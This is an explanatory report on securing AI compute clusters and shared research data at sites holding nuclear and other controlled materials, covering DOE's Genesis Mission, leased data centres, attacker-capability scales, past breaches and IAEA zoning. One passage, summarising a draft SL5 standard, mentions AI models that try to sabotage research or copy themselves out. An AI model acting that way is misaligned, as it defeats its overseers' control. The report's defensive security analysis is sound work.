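# Cybersecurity of AI computing facilities and shared data at sites that hold controlled materials

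## What is being brought together at these sites, and why

Some sites hold nuclear, biological or chemical materials that their operators must by law protect and account for. Several of them now also run large computer clusters for artificial intelligence (AI), and the US government is preparing to lease land at others to companies that want to build AI data centres. The clusters draw on data from many institutions and run software that outsiders wrote. Cybersecurity at such a site has to keep intruders out of the cluster and its data, and keep problems in the cluster from reaching the computers that help protect the materials. Most of what the public can learn about this work comes from the US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants and 17 national laboratories.

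### Controlled materials and the people who protect them

The term "controlled materials" covers nuclear, biological and chemical materials. The Savannah River Site, a federal reservation of 310 square miles in South Carolina, produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*. Its staff still manage nuclear waste and dispose of nuclear materials. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta keeps one of the world's two declared stocks of the smallpox virus. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, in southern England, keeps small quantities of nerve agent for testing protective equipment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention permits.

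Sites protect these holdings through three disciplines. Guarding, which specialists call physical protection, uses fences, locks, alarms and armed officers. Accounting means keeping a measured record of how much material there is and where it is, then checking that record against the stock to detect theft or false entries. Accountants can weigh plutonium, but a virus multiplies, so they track the vials and the people who handle them instead. Computer security protects the machines that guards and accountants now depend on, such as alarm displays, badge readers and inventory databases. Those computers, sensors and records make up the site's material-protection systems.

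### How an AI cluster works

An AI cluster consists of many computers with AI processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), connected by a fast network so that they can work as one machine. National laboratories generally build and run their clusters as high-performance computing (HPC) systems, or supercomputers.

*High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-223, gives the standard description of a high-performance computing (HPC) system. It divides the system into an access zone, a management zone, a computing zone and a data storage zone. It offers this division as a conceptual guide, not a checklist, and real machines vary. The zones are easiest to understand by following one job, such as training a materials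 scientist's model to recognise structures in x-ray images.

She starts in the access zone, which connects to outside networks. Login computers there check who she is and what she may use, and separate data-transfer computers take in her images. The images go to the storage zone, on a parallel file system, which is a group of servers that acts as a single disk and lets thousands of processors read from it at once. Guo and colleagues write that these systems hold petabytes and sometimes exabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and can read and write at up to terabytes per second.

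Next she submits a short script that specifies how many computers she needs, for how long, and which program they should run. A scheduler in the management zone queues the request and assigns computers as they become free. Administrators use the same zone to install software on every computer in the cluster, manage user identities, collect audit records and look for vulnerabilities. This makes it the most powerful part of the system and the part ordinary users have least reason to access.

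Training happens in the computing zone, which may have a handful of computers, called nodes, or tens of thousands. In the most common arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model and reads a different batch of images. Each GPU calculates how the model's internal numbers should change to reduce errors, and then all the GPUs combine their results over the fast network so that the copies stay identical. They repeat this cycle many thousands of times. Maintenance traffic between zones typically travels over a slower, separate network.

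The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, to the storage zone. When the job ends, the scientist retrieves the finished model through the access zone. Some centres delete old files from the fast storage, so users must move anything they want to keep before then. One job can therefore leave the original images, several checkpoints, a finished model and an archived copy in different places, and all of them may need protection.

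HPC systems are designed for speed and sharing. Guo and colleagues note that most of them serve several projects and user communities at once, which makes security more complicated than on an ordinary office network. In the storage zone, they explain, most HPC file systems rely on the operating system of each attached computer to enforce the rules about who may read what. A rogue computer that attached itself would have complete control of all the data, so they advise operators never to attach these file systems to anything outside the security boundary.

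### Data that stay with their owners

The scientist in this example brought her own images, but large scientific models need far more data than one group has. Those data usually belong to many owners who would rather not hand them over to a central archive. Federated data are the usual compromise. Each owner keeps control of its datasets, but people can find and use them through one shared system.

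DOE's shared system is the American Science Cloud (AmSC), a layer of common services over computers, instruments and data stores that the laboratories already run. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes AmSC as a system that "federates rather than centralizes". Glenn Lockwood points out in his notes on supercomputing projects that, despite its name, AmSC has virtually nothing to do with commercial cloud providers, and that DOE chose to build its own cloud.

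ESnet's *Demo descriptions*, a programme for a 2026 meeting of DOE's research network, describes a small demonstration of the mechanism planned by Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. A Fermilab user uploads a dataset to the laboratory's platform and enters a description of it in the laboratory's catalogue. Software then copies only the description into the catalogue for the whole American Science Cloud (AmSC). A researcher elsewhere finds the entry there and uses an AmSC service to copy the data to another computing centre, possibly the one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. AmSC's *Data Catalog* calls the central register a "catalog of catalogs". It holds mostly references, and the owners of the data remain responsible for their entries.

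"Federated" here describes who owns the data and who controls access to them, and the data may still move. In the Fermilab case, the last step is to copy the data to another laboratory, where different staff look after the copy. Some owners cannot allow that step. Li, Chunduru and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL*, mention protected information, export-controlled measurements and companies' proprietary data. They found that AmSC's early services could host models and run jobs but could not train one model across institutions that cannot pool their data.

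Computing also crosses institutional borders. A scientist from the US Department of Agriculture can scan samples at the Advanced Light Source, an x-ray facility in California, process the scans on a supercomputer in Illinois and publish the results for agricultural researchers in general. Dylan McReynolds, who leads a data team at the facility, gave this example in an interview with Cindy Lee. In terms of the four zones, a user at one laboratory comes in through the access zone of another, and the second laboratory relies on someone else's check of the user's identity.

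### The Genesis Mission

Laboratories have shared computers and data for decades, but the present scale is a result of federal policy. On November 24, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He ordered DOE to build one platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure commercial clouds, AI models and federal scientific datasets, which he described as the largest collection of such data in the world. Researchers are to use the platform to train scientific foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision. The order also gives DOE security duties, including vetting outside users.

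The order lists production plants and "national security sites" among the resources to combine, along with universities and private companies, so AI and controlled materials are being brought together partly on purpose. The Department of Energy (DOE) fact sheet *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* (April 2026) describes a system for open, restricted and classified environments that connects computing to the production and experimental facilities of DOE and of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE in charge of nuclear weapons. Staff from all 17 laboratories are working on the system.

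Some of the science is nuclear too. Savannah River National Laboratory is using AI to study the gases that escape when operators turn nuclear waste into glass for long-term storage, according to Silvia Oakland's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (GovCIO Media, 2026). The laboratory's director, Johney Green, expects a better understanding of the physics to reduce downtime. Idaho National Laboratory, a centre of reactor research, is building a set of cooperating AI agents called Prometheus to help with every stage of a nuclear reactor's life. ESnet's programme lists Prometheus's partners as three other national laboratories, AmSC, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Nvidia and several reactor and AI companies. A project like this brings a nuclear laboratory, many institutions' knowledge and a good deal of outside software into one system because the people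 running it find the mixture useful.

Congress appropriated $40 million for AmSC four months before the mission was announced, Lockwood notes, and DOE then adopted it as the mission's platform. It grew quickly during 2026. In May only DOE laboratories could log in, and users could submit jobs remotely at three computing centres, according to the slides *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026). In July DOE announced 278 research awards to teams from 342 institutions, including national laboratories, other federal research facilities, universities and companies, and promised the teams access to the platform.

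That figure reflects who is entitled to access more than who uses it. The American Science Cloud's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* limits access to first-phase award teams that DOE has approved for the Model Access Gateway, the service through which users reach commercial and open AI models. How many of the 342 organisations have working accounts is not public. The planned user population is still large, and most of it works outside the laboratory sites.

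DOE probably met its first deadline, given the loose wording of Trump's order, though it had not yet opened a general service. The order gave the department 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability on at least one national challenge, but did not define what would count. DOE showed the platform on July 22, a month early, at a summit in Washington. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video that came after several delays, and some in the audience felt let down, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. DOE does not appear to have formally declared the milestone met. The work scientists were already doing on AmSC is better evidence than the video. McReynolds's group had moved its file transfers onto the platform and had begun using its job scheduler to reconstruct x-ray images.

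The programme has since grown faster than its budget. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reported on November 23 that around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, that companies had pledged $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing and model access, and that the mission's industry and university consortium had about 70 members, up from 40 in July. Congress had not passed 2027 funding. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft recommended at most about $468 million for work related to the mission. This leaves security staff in an awkward position, with a growing list of users and an unsettled budget.

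### Laboratory clusters and leased data centres

Two kinds of computing facility stand on the same federal land. One is a laboratory's own cluster, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The other is a private data centre that a company builds on part of the reservation under a lease from DOE. News reports often confuse the two, although they have little in common except their location.

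| | Laboratory's own cluster | Private data centre on leased land |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | DOE, with the laboratory as operator | A company or group of companies |
| Money | Mostly federal budgets | Private capital |
| Users | Researchers whom the laboratory or a partner has approved | The company's customers |
| Power and water | The laboratory arranges them | The tenant finds them, at least under the Idaho terms |
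| Link to controlled materials | Same organisation, and sometimes the same staff and data | Same reservation and neighbouring land |
| Typical size | Tens of megawatts (Frontier draws about 25 at full load) | 1,000 megawatts and more |

Most of the cybersecurity questions about federated data and outside partners arise at the laboratory's own cluster. A leased data centre raises concerns about thousands of construction workers, new power plants, and a large commercial neighbour whose computers DOE does not run. Both sets of concerns could arise together if a laboratory rented computing from a tenant next door, but a lease alone does not connect the tenant to the laboratory's network.

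DOE began by listing 16 possible sites for leasing in April 2025, and that July it narrowed the list to Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, and the Paducah and Savannah River sites. These sites are attractive mostly because they have spare land and transmission lines, and once housed plants that used a great deal of electricity. The four projects have since developed very differently.

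Paducah, in western Kentucky, is the furthest along. The plant there enriched uranium until 2013. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), dated July 29, names the investment firm Brookfield as developer and operator of a 1.8-gigawatt data centre campus, to be built with more than $100 billion of private money and completed in 2031. State regulators still had to approve the power agreement. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reports that decades' worth of uranium waste is still stored at the site and that cleanup is expected to end in 2065. If both dates hold, the data centre will operate alongside the nuclear cleanup for more than thirty years.

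On July 20, 2026, NNSA chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power. NNSA stressed that the choice was not a final award. According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, the lease still depends on negotiations, permits, and safety and security reviews. Those reviews matter more at Savannah River than at the other three projects because it has the closest historical ties to weapons materials.

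DOE offered two parcels at Oak Ridge for data centres, one of them partly on the site of a plant that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. It has turned down companies' proposals for now so that it can finish leases in Kentucky and Ohio, Pounds reported on August 26, 2026, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman would not rule out data centres there later. Oak Ridge also shows most clearly that the two kinds of facility are separate, since the laboratory's supercomputers are still running.

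The scale of development in Idaho is the hardest to estimate. DOE identified nearly 44,000 acres for possible leasing and planned to choose applicants by December 19, 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, by lawyers at Hogan Lovells, explains that DOE would not let tenants use its internal electricity network or its water rights, so a developer would have to secure its own power and water. It adds that DOE has usually encouraged tenants in Idaho to buy services from the contractor that runs the laboratory. Such arrangements deserve a security officer's attention because they can bring the same people and vehicles onto both the leased land and the laboratory site.

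The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment site in southern Ohio that is not one of the four. DOE announced a 10-gigawatt development there in March 2026 with SB Energy, a company of the Japanese investor SoftBank. *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI had signed a ten-year lease for what is evidently the same project, with 8 gigawatts of computing on a mixture of private land and the old federal site. The project's planned power is several hundred times what Frontier uses.

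Britain has a smaller counterpart at Culham in Oxfordshire, the home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority's fusion research. In January 2025 the government chose it as the first AI Growth Zone, an area where data centres get quicker planning approval and help with power. Ministers wanted a private partner to build there on public land, so Culham is more like Paducah than Frontier. As at the American sites, the attractions were publicly owned land and a strong grid connection, which Culham had needed for its large fusion experiment. Its materials are less of a concern. The main one is tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel in fusion experiments, which international nuclear safeguards do not count as nuclear material.

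## Deciding what to protect and against whom

In a threat assessment, security staff list what a site has, estimate the harm if someone steals, alters or disables it, and decide which attackers to plan for. Later choices, such as how far to separate the cluster from the rest of the site, depend on this assessment.

The example site from here on is an invented laboratory. It has a guarded building where staff store and measure nuclear materials. It also runs an AI cluster elsewhere on the grounds, with 500 nodes of eight processors each (4,000 in total). The cluster has 3,000 users, 1,000 of whom work for other organisations, and stores 500 terabytes of data belonging to four institutions. The laboratory keeps its secret records about the materials on other computers.

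### What an intruder could steal, alter or stop

The material-protection systems are the highest priority at any such site. A stolen copy of their data would help a thief plan, and an outage would force guards to rely on patrols and accountants to rely on paper records. Altered data would be worse than either, because a false inventory entry could hide missing material while everything looked normal. Corporate security assessments usually focus on data theft, so a team that borrows one will probably underestimate the risk of alteration.

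For secret data, confidentiality comes first, as usual. In the United States, much of this data is Restricted Data, the legal category for secret information on nuclear weapons and special nuclear material. Losing access to such records for a week is a nuisance, but a site cannot take back a copy that a foreign intelligence service has obtained. Biological sites have an extra reason to worry about theft, because a skilled laboratory can rebuild some viruses from their genetic sequences. For those viruses, stolen data can partly replace the physical material, which is not possible with plutonium.

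The value of a credential (a password, cryptographic key or badge) depends on what it gives access to. A student's login opens one project folder, while an administrator's opens the management zone and, through it, every computer in the cluster.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough processors can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, gives the standard argument for guarding them, which is that the data, computing and research behind a model are expensive but running a stolen copy is cheap. The report cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Most laboratory models cost far less to train, and laboratories publish many of them, after which there is no point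 in guarding copies. A laboratory's weights are more often sensitive because a model can reproduce parts of its training data.

Computing time is the least worrying thing to lose. Some of the intruders who broke into European supercomputers in 2020 apparently wanted little more than processors for mining cryptocurrency. But an administrator who finds an intruder on the cluster cannot tell at first whether they came for the processors or the data.

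### How capable the attackers are

RAND also supplied the scale that most people now use to rate attackers. It has five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. The table condenses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | Comparable effort | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
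|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 can likely stop most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access | Criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely stop them |
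| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely stop most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the strongest states care about most | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

The wording weakens in the last row, and RAND meant it to.

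To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, industry and AI companies and listed 38 methods of stealing model weights. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then put each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the corresponding attack. Eight of the 38 methods looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for state services. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

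The scale needs some adjustment at a site with controlled materials. RAND studied only the theft of model weights, so its levels do not cover alteration or stoppage, which matter most for material-protection systems. It also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, though it acknowledged that the measures overlap only partly. A materials site should probably assess insiders separately. It may employ an engineer with a clearance, a badge for the guarded building and an account on the cluster, and an outsider's hacking skill, however great, is not equivalent to that combination of access.

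Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the scheme to know-how, the techniques that researchers carry in their heads and mention at conferences, and counted 44 ways to steal it. Their experts rated several of these as feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that one organisation could reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its know-how. A materials site can likewise choose a level for each asset.

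In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the highest security level, which they want leading AI companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. Their threat model adds sabotage, as well as AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. They treat such models as a form of insider threat, but the draft has no measures aimed specifically at them. Much of the draft adapts US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and they leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. A weapons laboratory already has such rooms and government clearances, but its open science cluster, with a thousand outside users, normally runs without either.

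There is fairly wide agreement that states are the attackers to worry about. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but a deterrence strategy is not an obvious product for them. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) names state military and intelligence organisations, terrorist groups and international crime organisations as growing sources of threat to the department.

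RAND set its budgets in 2024, and AI has since made technical skill easier to acquire. Robert Roser, the security chief at Idaho National Laboratory, said that someone "who isn't particularly technical" can now learn to do very technical things with AI, according to FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026). In November 2026, US officials disclosed a breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies. The officials believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released in July for defensive work, according to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). A site that planned in 2024 for a lone professional should probably now plan for something closer to the ten-person team.

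### How trouble in the cluster could reach the materials

A breach of the AI cluster could put the controlled materials at risk by revealing information about them, spreading through networks or utilities that the cluster shares with the systems protecting them, or exposing people who have access to both the cluster and the materials. There is no publicly documented case of an intruder entering through an AI cluster and reaching controlled materials or the systems that guard them.

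That is less reassuring than it sounds. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says there is a lack of public information about cyber incidents at nuclear plants, partly because operators and governments fear that disclosure would damage trust. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The known cases also involve document servers, web applications, office networks and payroll records, so they are evidence of how nuclear organisations get breached but only indirect evidence about computing clusters.

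#### Information about the materials

In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers used it before Microsoft had a fix. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reported that Microsoft traced attacks back to July 7 and named three Chinese groups. The attacks reached DOE on July 18, and the department's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed to reporters that NNSA was among the victims, according to Cyber Daily.

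The intruders apparently gained only modest access. DOE said "a very small number of systems" were affected and credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, since the flaw existed only in SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves. No sensitive or classified information was known to be lost, according to one unnamed person quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached In Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, a Bloomberg story written within days of the discovery. Elsewhere in the same campaign, the hackers had taken passwords and login tokens, which can keep working after a victim installs the fix.

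One of the victims was the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. ExecutiveBiz dates the intrusion into the plant's IT systems to July 18, the day before Microsoft issued patches, while Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* dates it to August and leaves open whether Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals were responsible. Press accounts say only that the production systems were likely isolated, and the public does not know which documents, if any, the intruders read. Information can also leak without hacking. In August 2025, the plant's operator, a Honeywell subsidiary, reached a settlement over classified information that had gone to people without the clearance or the need to know it, according to the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal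 Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025).

The case of Sellafield, a site in north-west England that stores plutonium, uranium and spent fuel, more clearly involved information about the materials themselves. In June 2024 the company that runs the site pleaded guilty to three offences, in the first prosecution that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had brought under the country's 2003 nuclear security regulations. According to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024), the company had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its IT network. It had also not arranged the annual checks by an approved tester that its own security plan required for both its IT and its operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. In October the court fined the company £332,500 and added £53,253 in costs.

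Computer Weekly reports that the data can include movements of nuclear inventory, which a thief would most want to know. According to NucNet, 75 percent of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. *The Guardian* had reported that groups linked to China and Russia had compromised the site, but the company and the British government denied it, according to The Record. The regulator's finding deserves some weight, but the company had skipped annual tests, so it had fewer chances to find evidence of an attack.

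An ONR inspector noted in 2023 that Sellafield might need up to 18 months to restore normal IT operations after a successful ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment. Such an attack could also disrupt work to make the most hazardous parts of the site safer. ONR (2025) has since moved the company from its strictest level of attention to the middle one, citing better management and a new security chief, but says more work remains.

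#### Shared networks and utilities

An intrusion at Idaho National Laboratory in 2020 began in its DMZ ("demilitarised zone"), the buffer at the edge of a network where an organisation puts applications that face the internet. A developer had installed an application there that used an open-source forms library with a known flaw, and the system still had its default credentials. The laboratory had no inventory of the applications in the zone. Its monitoring tools raised an alert, but staff had turned off their automatic responses after users complained that they slowed things down.

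Investigators attributed the intrusion to APT41, a hacking group linked to China. According to both FedTech and MeriTalk, the laboratory noticed it within 24 hours and had disconnected the whole zone from the internet after about 36. Roser does not say in either account of his talk whether the attackers took data or got beyond the outer zone, so the public record leaves both questions open. The case also shows why RAND's table should not be read too literally, since a group with state links got in through a mistake that an amateur could have exploited.

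In 2003 Slammer, a worm that copied itself across the internet, crossed from an office network into management and operational systems at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, as Chatham House recounts. It knocked out a display of safety data for almost five hours while the reactor was shut down. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that were processing uranium, a controlled material, at Natanz in Iran. It altered the instructions to the centrifuges' controllers while operators saw normal readings. Neither program is known to have touched the systems that guard controlled material or account for it, and neither entered through a computing cluster.

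In most other public cases, attackers breached the outer systems but reportedly did not reach the inner ones. Hackers entered the Air Force's Cloud One platform in early 2026 without affecting any classified or mission-critical systems, according to an unnamed person cited in the Associated Press's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). Accounts of the CIA breach were similar. This is an encouraging sign that separating secret networks works, but the evidence comes largely from what the victims and people close to them chose to tell reporters.

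Shared utilities are a less obvious connection between the cluster and the materials building. The example cluster needs 5 megawatts before cooling if each node draws 10 kilowatts. If the same substation or chilled-water plant also serves the materials building, an attacker who could switch the cluster's load or cooling on and off might disturb the building's ventilation or alarms, at least until backup systems took over. No public case of this kind is known at a materials site, so an assessment should use the site's own drawings to determine whether it could happen there.

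#### People with access to both

On November 20, 2023, Idaho National Laboratory learned that thieves had taken staff records from an outside human resources system. The victims included many current and former employees of the laboratory's contractor and some employees of the Idaho Cleanup Project, which deals with nuclear waste at the same site, according to the laboratory's *November 2023 data breach update* (2023). The stolen data included Social Security numbers, salaries and bank details for many people, The Record reported.

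Such a list is useful to a spy because it identifies people who may have access to sensitive buildings, and salaries and bank details can hint at who needs money. RAND lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal model weights, and the experts in the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently named recruiting or tricking people as their greatest concern. A cluster's user database would reveal less about money but more about people's work, since it links names to projects and login times. The theft at Idaho is certain, but whether anyone has used the records to approach an employee is not public.

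### Ranking the example site's assets

The security team at the example site can score each asset from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (a catastrophe) for theft, alteration and stoppage. It should rank assets by their worst score and break ties with the next worst, because adding the scores could let several moderate harms outrank one catastrophe. The scores below are judgements, and another team might score some assets a point higher or lower.

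| Asset, in order of rank | If stolen | If altered | If stopped | Strongest attacker to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material-protection systems | 4 | 5 | 4 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
| Secret records about the materials | 5 | 4 | 2 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
| Logins of cluster administrators and of staff who also work in the materials building | 4 | 4 | 2 | Standard state operations (OC4) |
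| The four institutions' 500 terabytes | 3 | 4 | 2 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) |
| Unpublished model weights | 3 | 3 | 1 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) |
| Computing time | 1 | does not apply | 2 | Lone professionals (OC2) |

The institutions' data score higher for alteration than for theft because false data could spoil every model trained on it, possibly for months before anyone noticed. If the laboratory trained a model on secret records, the model's weights should move up to the same rank as the records. Logins need OC5 protection if one password works both on the cluster and in the materials building, which is a good reason to issue separate passwords.

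An asset's size also affects how easily its theft can be detected. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying all 500 terabytes would take more than four and a half days, long enough for someone to notice. Copying a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, would take less than two minutes, and copying a file of passwords would take an instant. Watching for large transfers therefore gives some protection to the datasets but very little to the smaller assets that rank above them.

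Computing time is easy to price. The cluster supplies 96,000 processor-hours a day, so at an assumed $2 per processor-hour, a lost day costs $192,000. The loss would be significant, but the laboratory could recover.

The team should expect account takeovers to be the most common incident. If attackers take over one account in 500 each year, the site will have six such incidents, about two of them through outside users. Its plans should therefore treat an occasional intruder on the cluster as normal. An open cluster with 1,000 outside users could hardly operate at SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels to reshape how an organisation works, with isolated rooms and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Planning for weaker attackers on the cluster is reasonable only if someone who takes it over still cannot use it to reach anything in the top two rows of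 the table.

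## Choosing how far to separate the AI cluster from the rest of the site

The example laboratory can tolerate six account takeovers a year on its cluster only if attackers cannot use the cluster to reach important systems. How firmly managers separate it from everything else depends mostly on what they are willing to ask users to give up. A machine in a locked room with no network is slower and harder to share than an open machine on the research network, and a USB stick can still infect it with malicious software.

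### Levels and zones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, publishes a widely used method for making this choice. Operators are required to follow it only if their national regulator adopts it.

An operator who follows the IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021) first identifies functions, such as detecting an intruder or recording a container's weight, and assigns each a level from 1 (strictest) to 5 based on the worst that could happen if an attacker took it over. The operator then groups systems that share a level and have similar connections into zones, each with its own boundary. A zone takes the strictest level among its functions, so a canteen menu installed on the alarm server would come under the alarm system's rules.

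The IAEA illustrates the levels with a nuclear power plant and tells operators to adapt them.

| Level | Example at a power plant | Main network rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor protection | Data may only flow out; no remote maintenance; two people present for sensitive work |
| 2 | Operational control | Data may only flow out, apart from acknowledgement and control signals; no remote maintenance |
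| 3 | Process displays in the control room | No internet; gateways limit traffic from level 4; remote maintenance case by case |
| 4 | Work orders and maintenance records | No internet; approved outside users may reach selected services |
| 5 | Office systems | Internet and remote access, with protections |

An open research cluster can only go at level 5, because its jobs download software from the internet, which even level 4 forbids. Material-protection systems belong at level 1 or 2. The IAEA lets operators choose the exact level, but its *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* repeats an older recommendation that they protect the computers used for guarding and accounting against manipulation and falsification. The example site has already given a false inventory entry its highest harm score. The IAEA also advises against any direct path through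 several zones, so an intruder who starts on the cluster should have to get through several boundaries, each of which may raise an alarm.

The direction in which data may flow between zones depends on whether the operator is more concerned about false commands or leaks. To guard against false commands, the IAEA lets data leave the strict zone but not enter it. For a zone that only manages sensitive information, it lets information enter but not leave. In the 1970s, at the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised the rule that protects secrecy, and Kenneth Biba formalised the one that protects integrity, meaning freedom from unauthorised change.

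A plutonium inventory needs both secrecy and integrity protection. Under the secrecy rule it can send data only to systems at least as secret as itself, and under the integrity rule it can accept data only from systems at least as trustworthy. An open cluster is neither as secret nor as trustworthy as the inventory, so the two should have no connection, not even a one-way gateway. The guards' alarm system should also have no connection to the cluster.

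This rules out some appealing projects. For example, a research group could not feed live camera footage to the cluster so that a model can spot unusual behaviour. It could instead train the model on staged footage, and security staff could then check the finished model, carry it into the strict zone and run it on a computer there. The group could no longer retrain the model every night on fresh data, but that is a small drawback compared with the risk of an open path from 3,000 user accounts to the cameras.

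Door systems are easy to overlook. The IAEA notes that fire and physical-protection systems often run through areas with different security levels. If the badge readers in the cluster hall share a system with those in the materials building, the guards' network extends into a room where equipment vendors work every week. Giving the cluster hall its own door system avoids this.

The IAEA's guidance covers only nuclear and radioactive materials, but its method does not depend on radioactivity. A biological laboratory can assign security levels to its freezer alarms and vial records in the same way.

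### Six places to put an AI workload

The table orders six arrangements by their distance from the laboratory's own network, not by how secure they are. A classified cloud comes after an air-gapped machine because it is at another location, although it has far more connections.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research cluster | The rest of the site, if a firm boundary surrounds the cluster | Almost nothing for users | Stolen logins; a forgotten link to a site network |
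| Restricted enclave | Export-controlled, medical or company data | Approval of every user, fewer tools, idle processors | Storage or administrators shared with the open side |
| Classified enclave | Secret records and models trained on them | A second cluster, cleared staff, no open collaboration | Insiders; secrets inside a file that a reviewer wrongly releases |
| Air-gapped machine | Secrets, and the correctness of critical systems | Hand-carried data and late updates | Infected drives; old software; a "temporary" cable |
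| Accredited classified cloud | Secret data, at a distance from the site | Long approval and dependence on one provider | Stolen identities; one error that affects many sites |
| Private data centre outside the inner fence | Laboratory systems, from the company's customers | The laboratory gets no computing from it | Contracts, staff or utilities that tie the two together |

The most useful single rule for the open cluster is that office computers may open connections to it, but it may never open connections to them. Researchers hardly notice this rule. The site still needs separate passwords, because the rule cannot stop someone from reusing a stolen login elsewhere.

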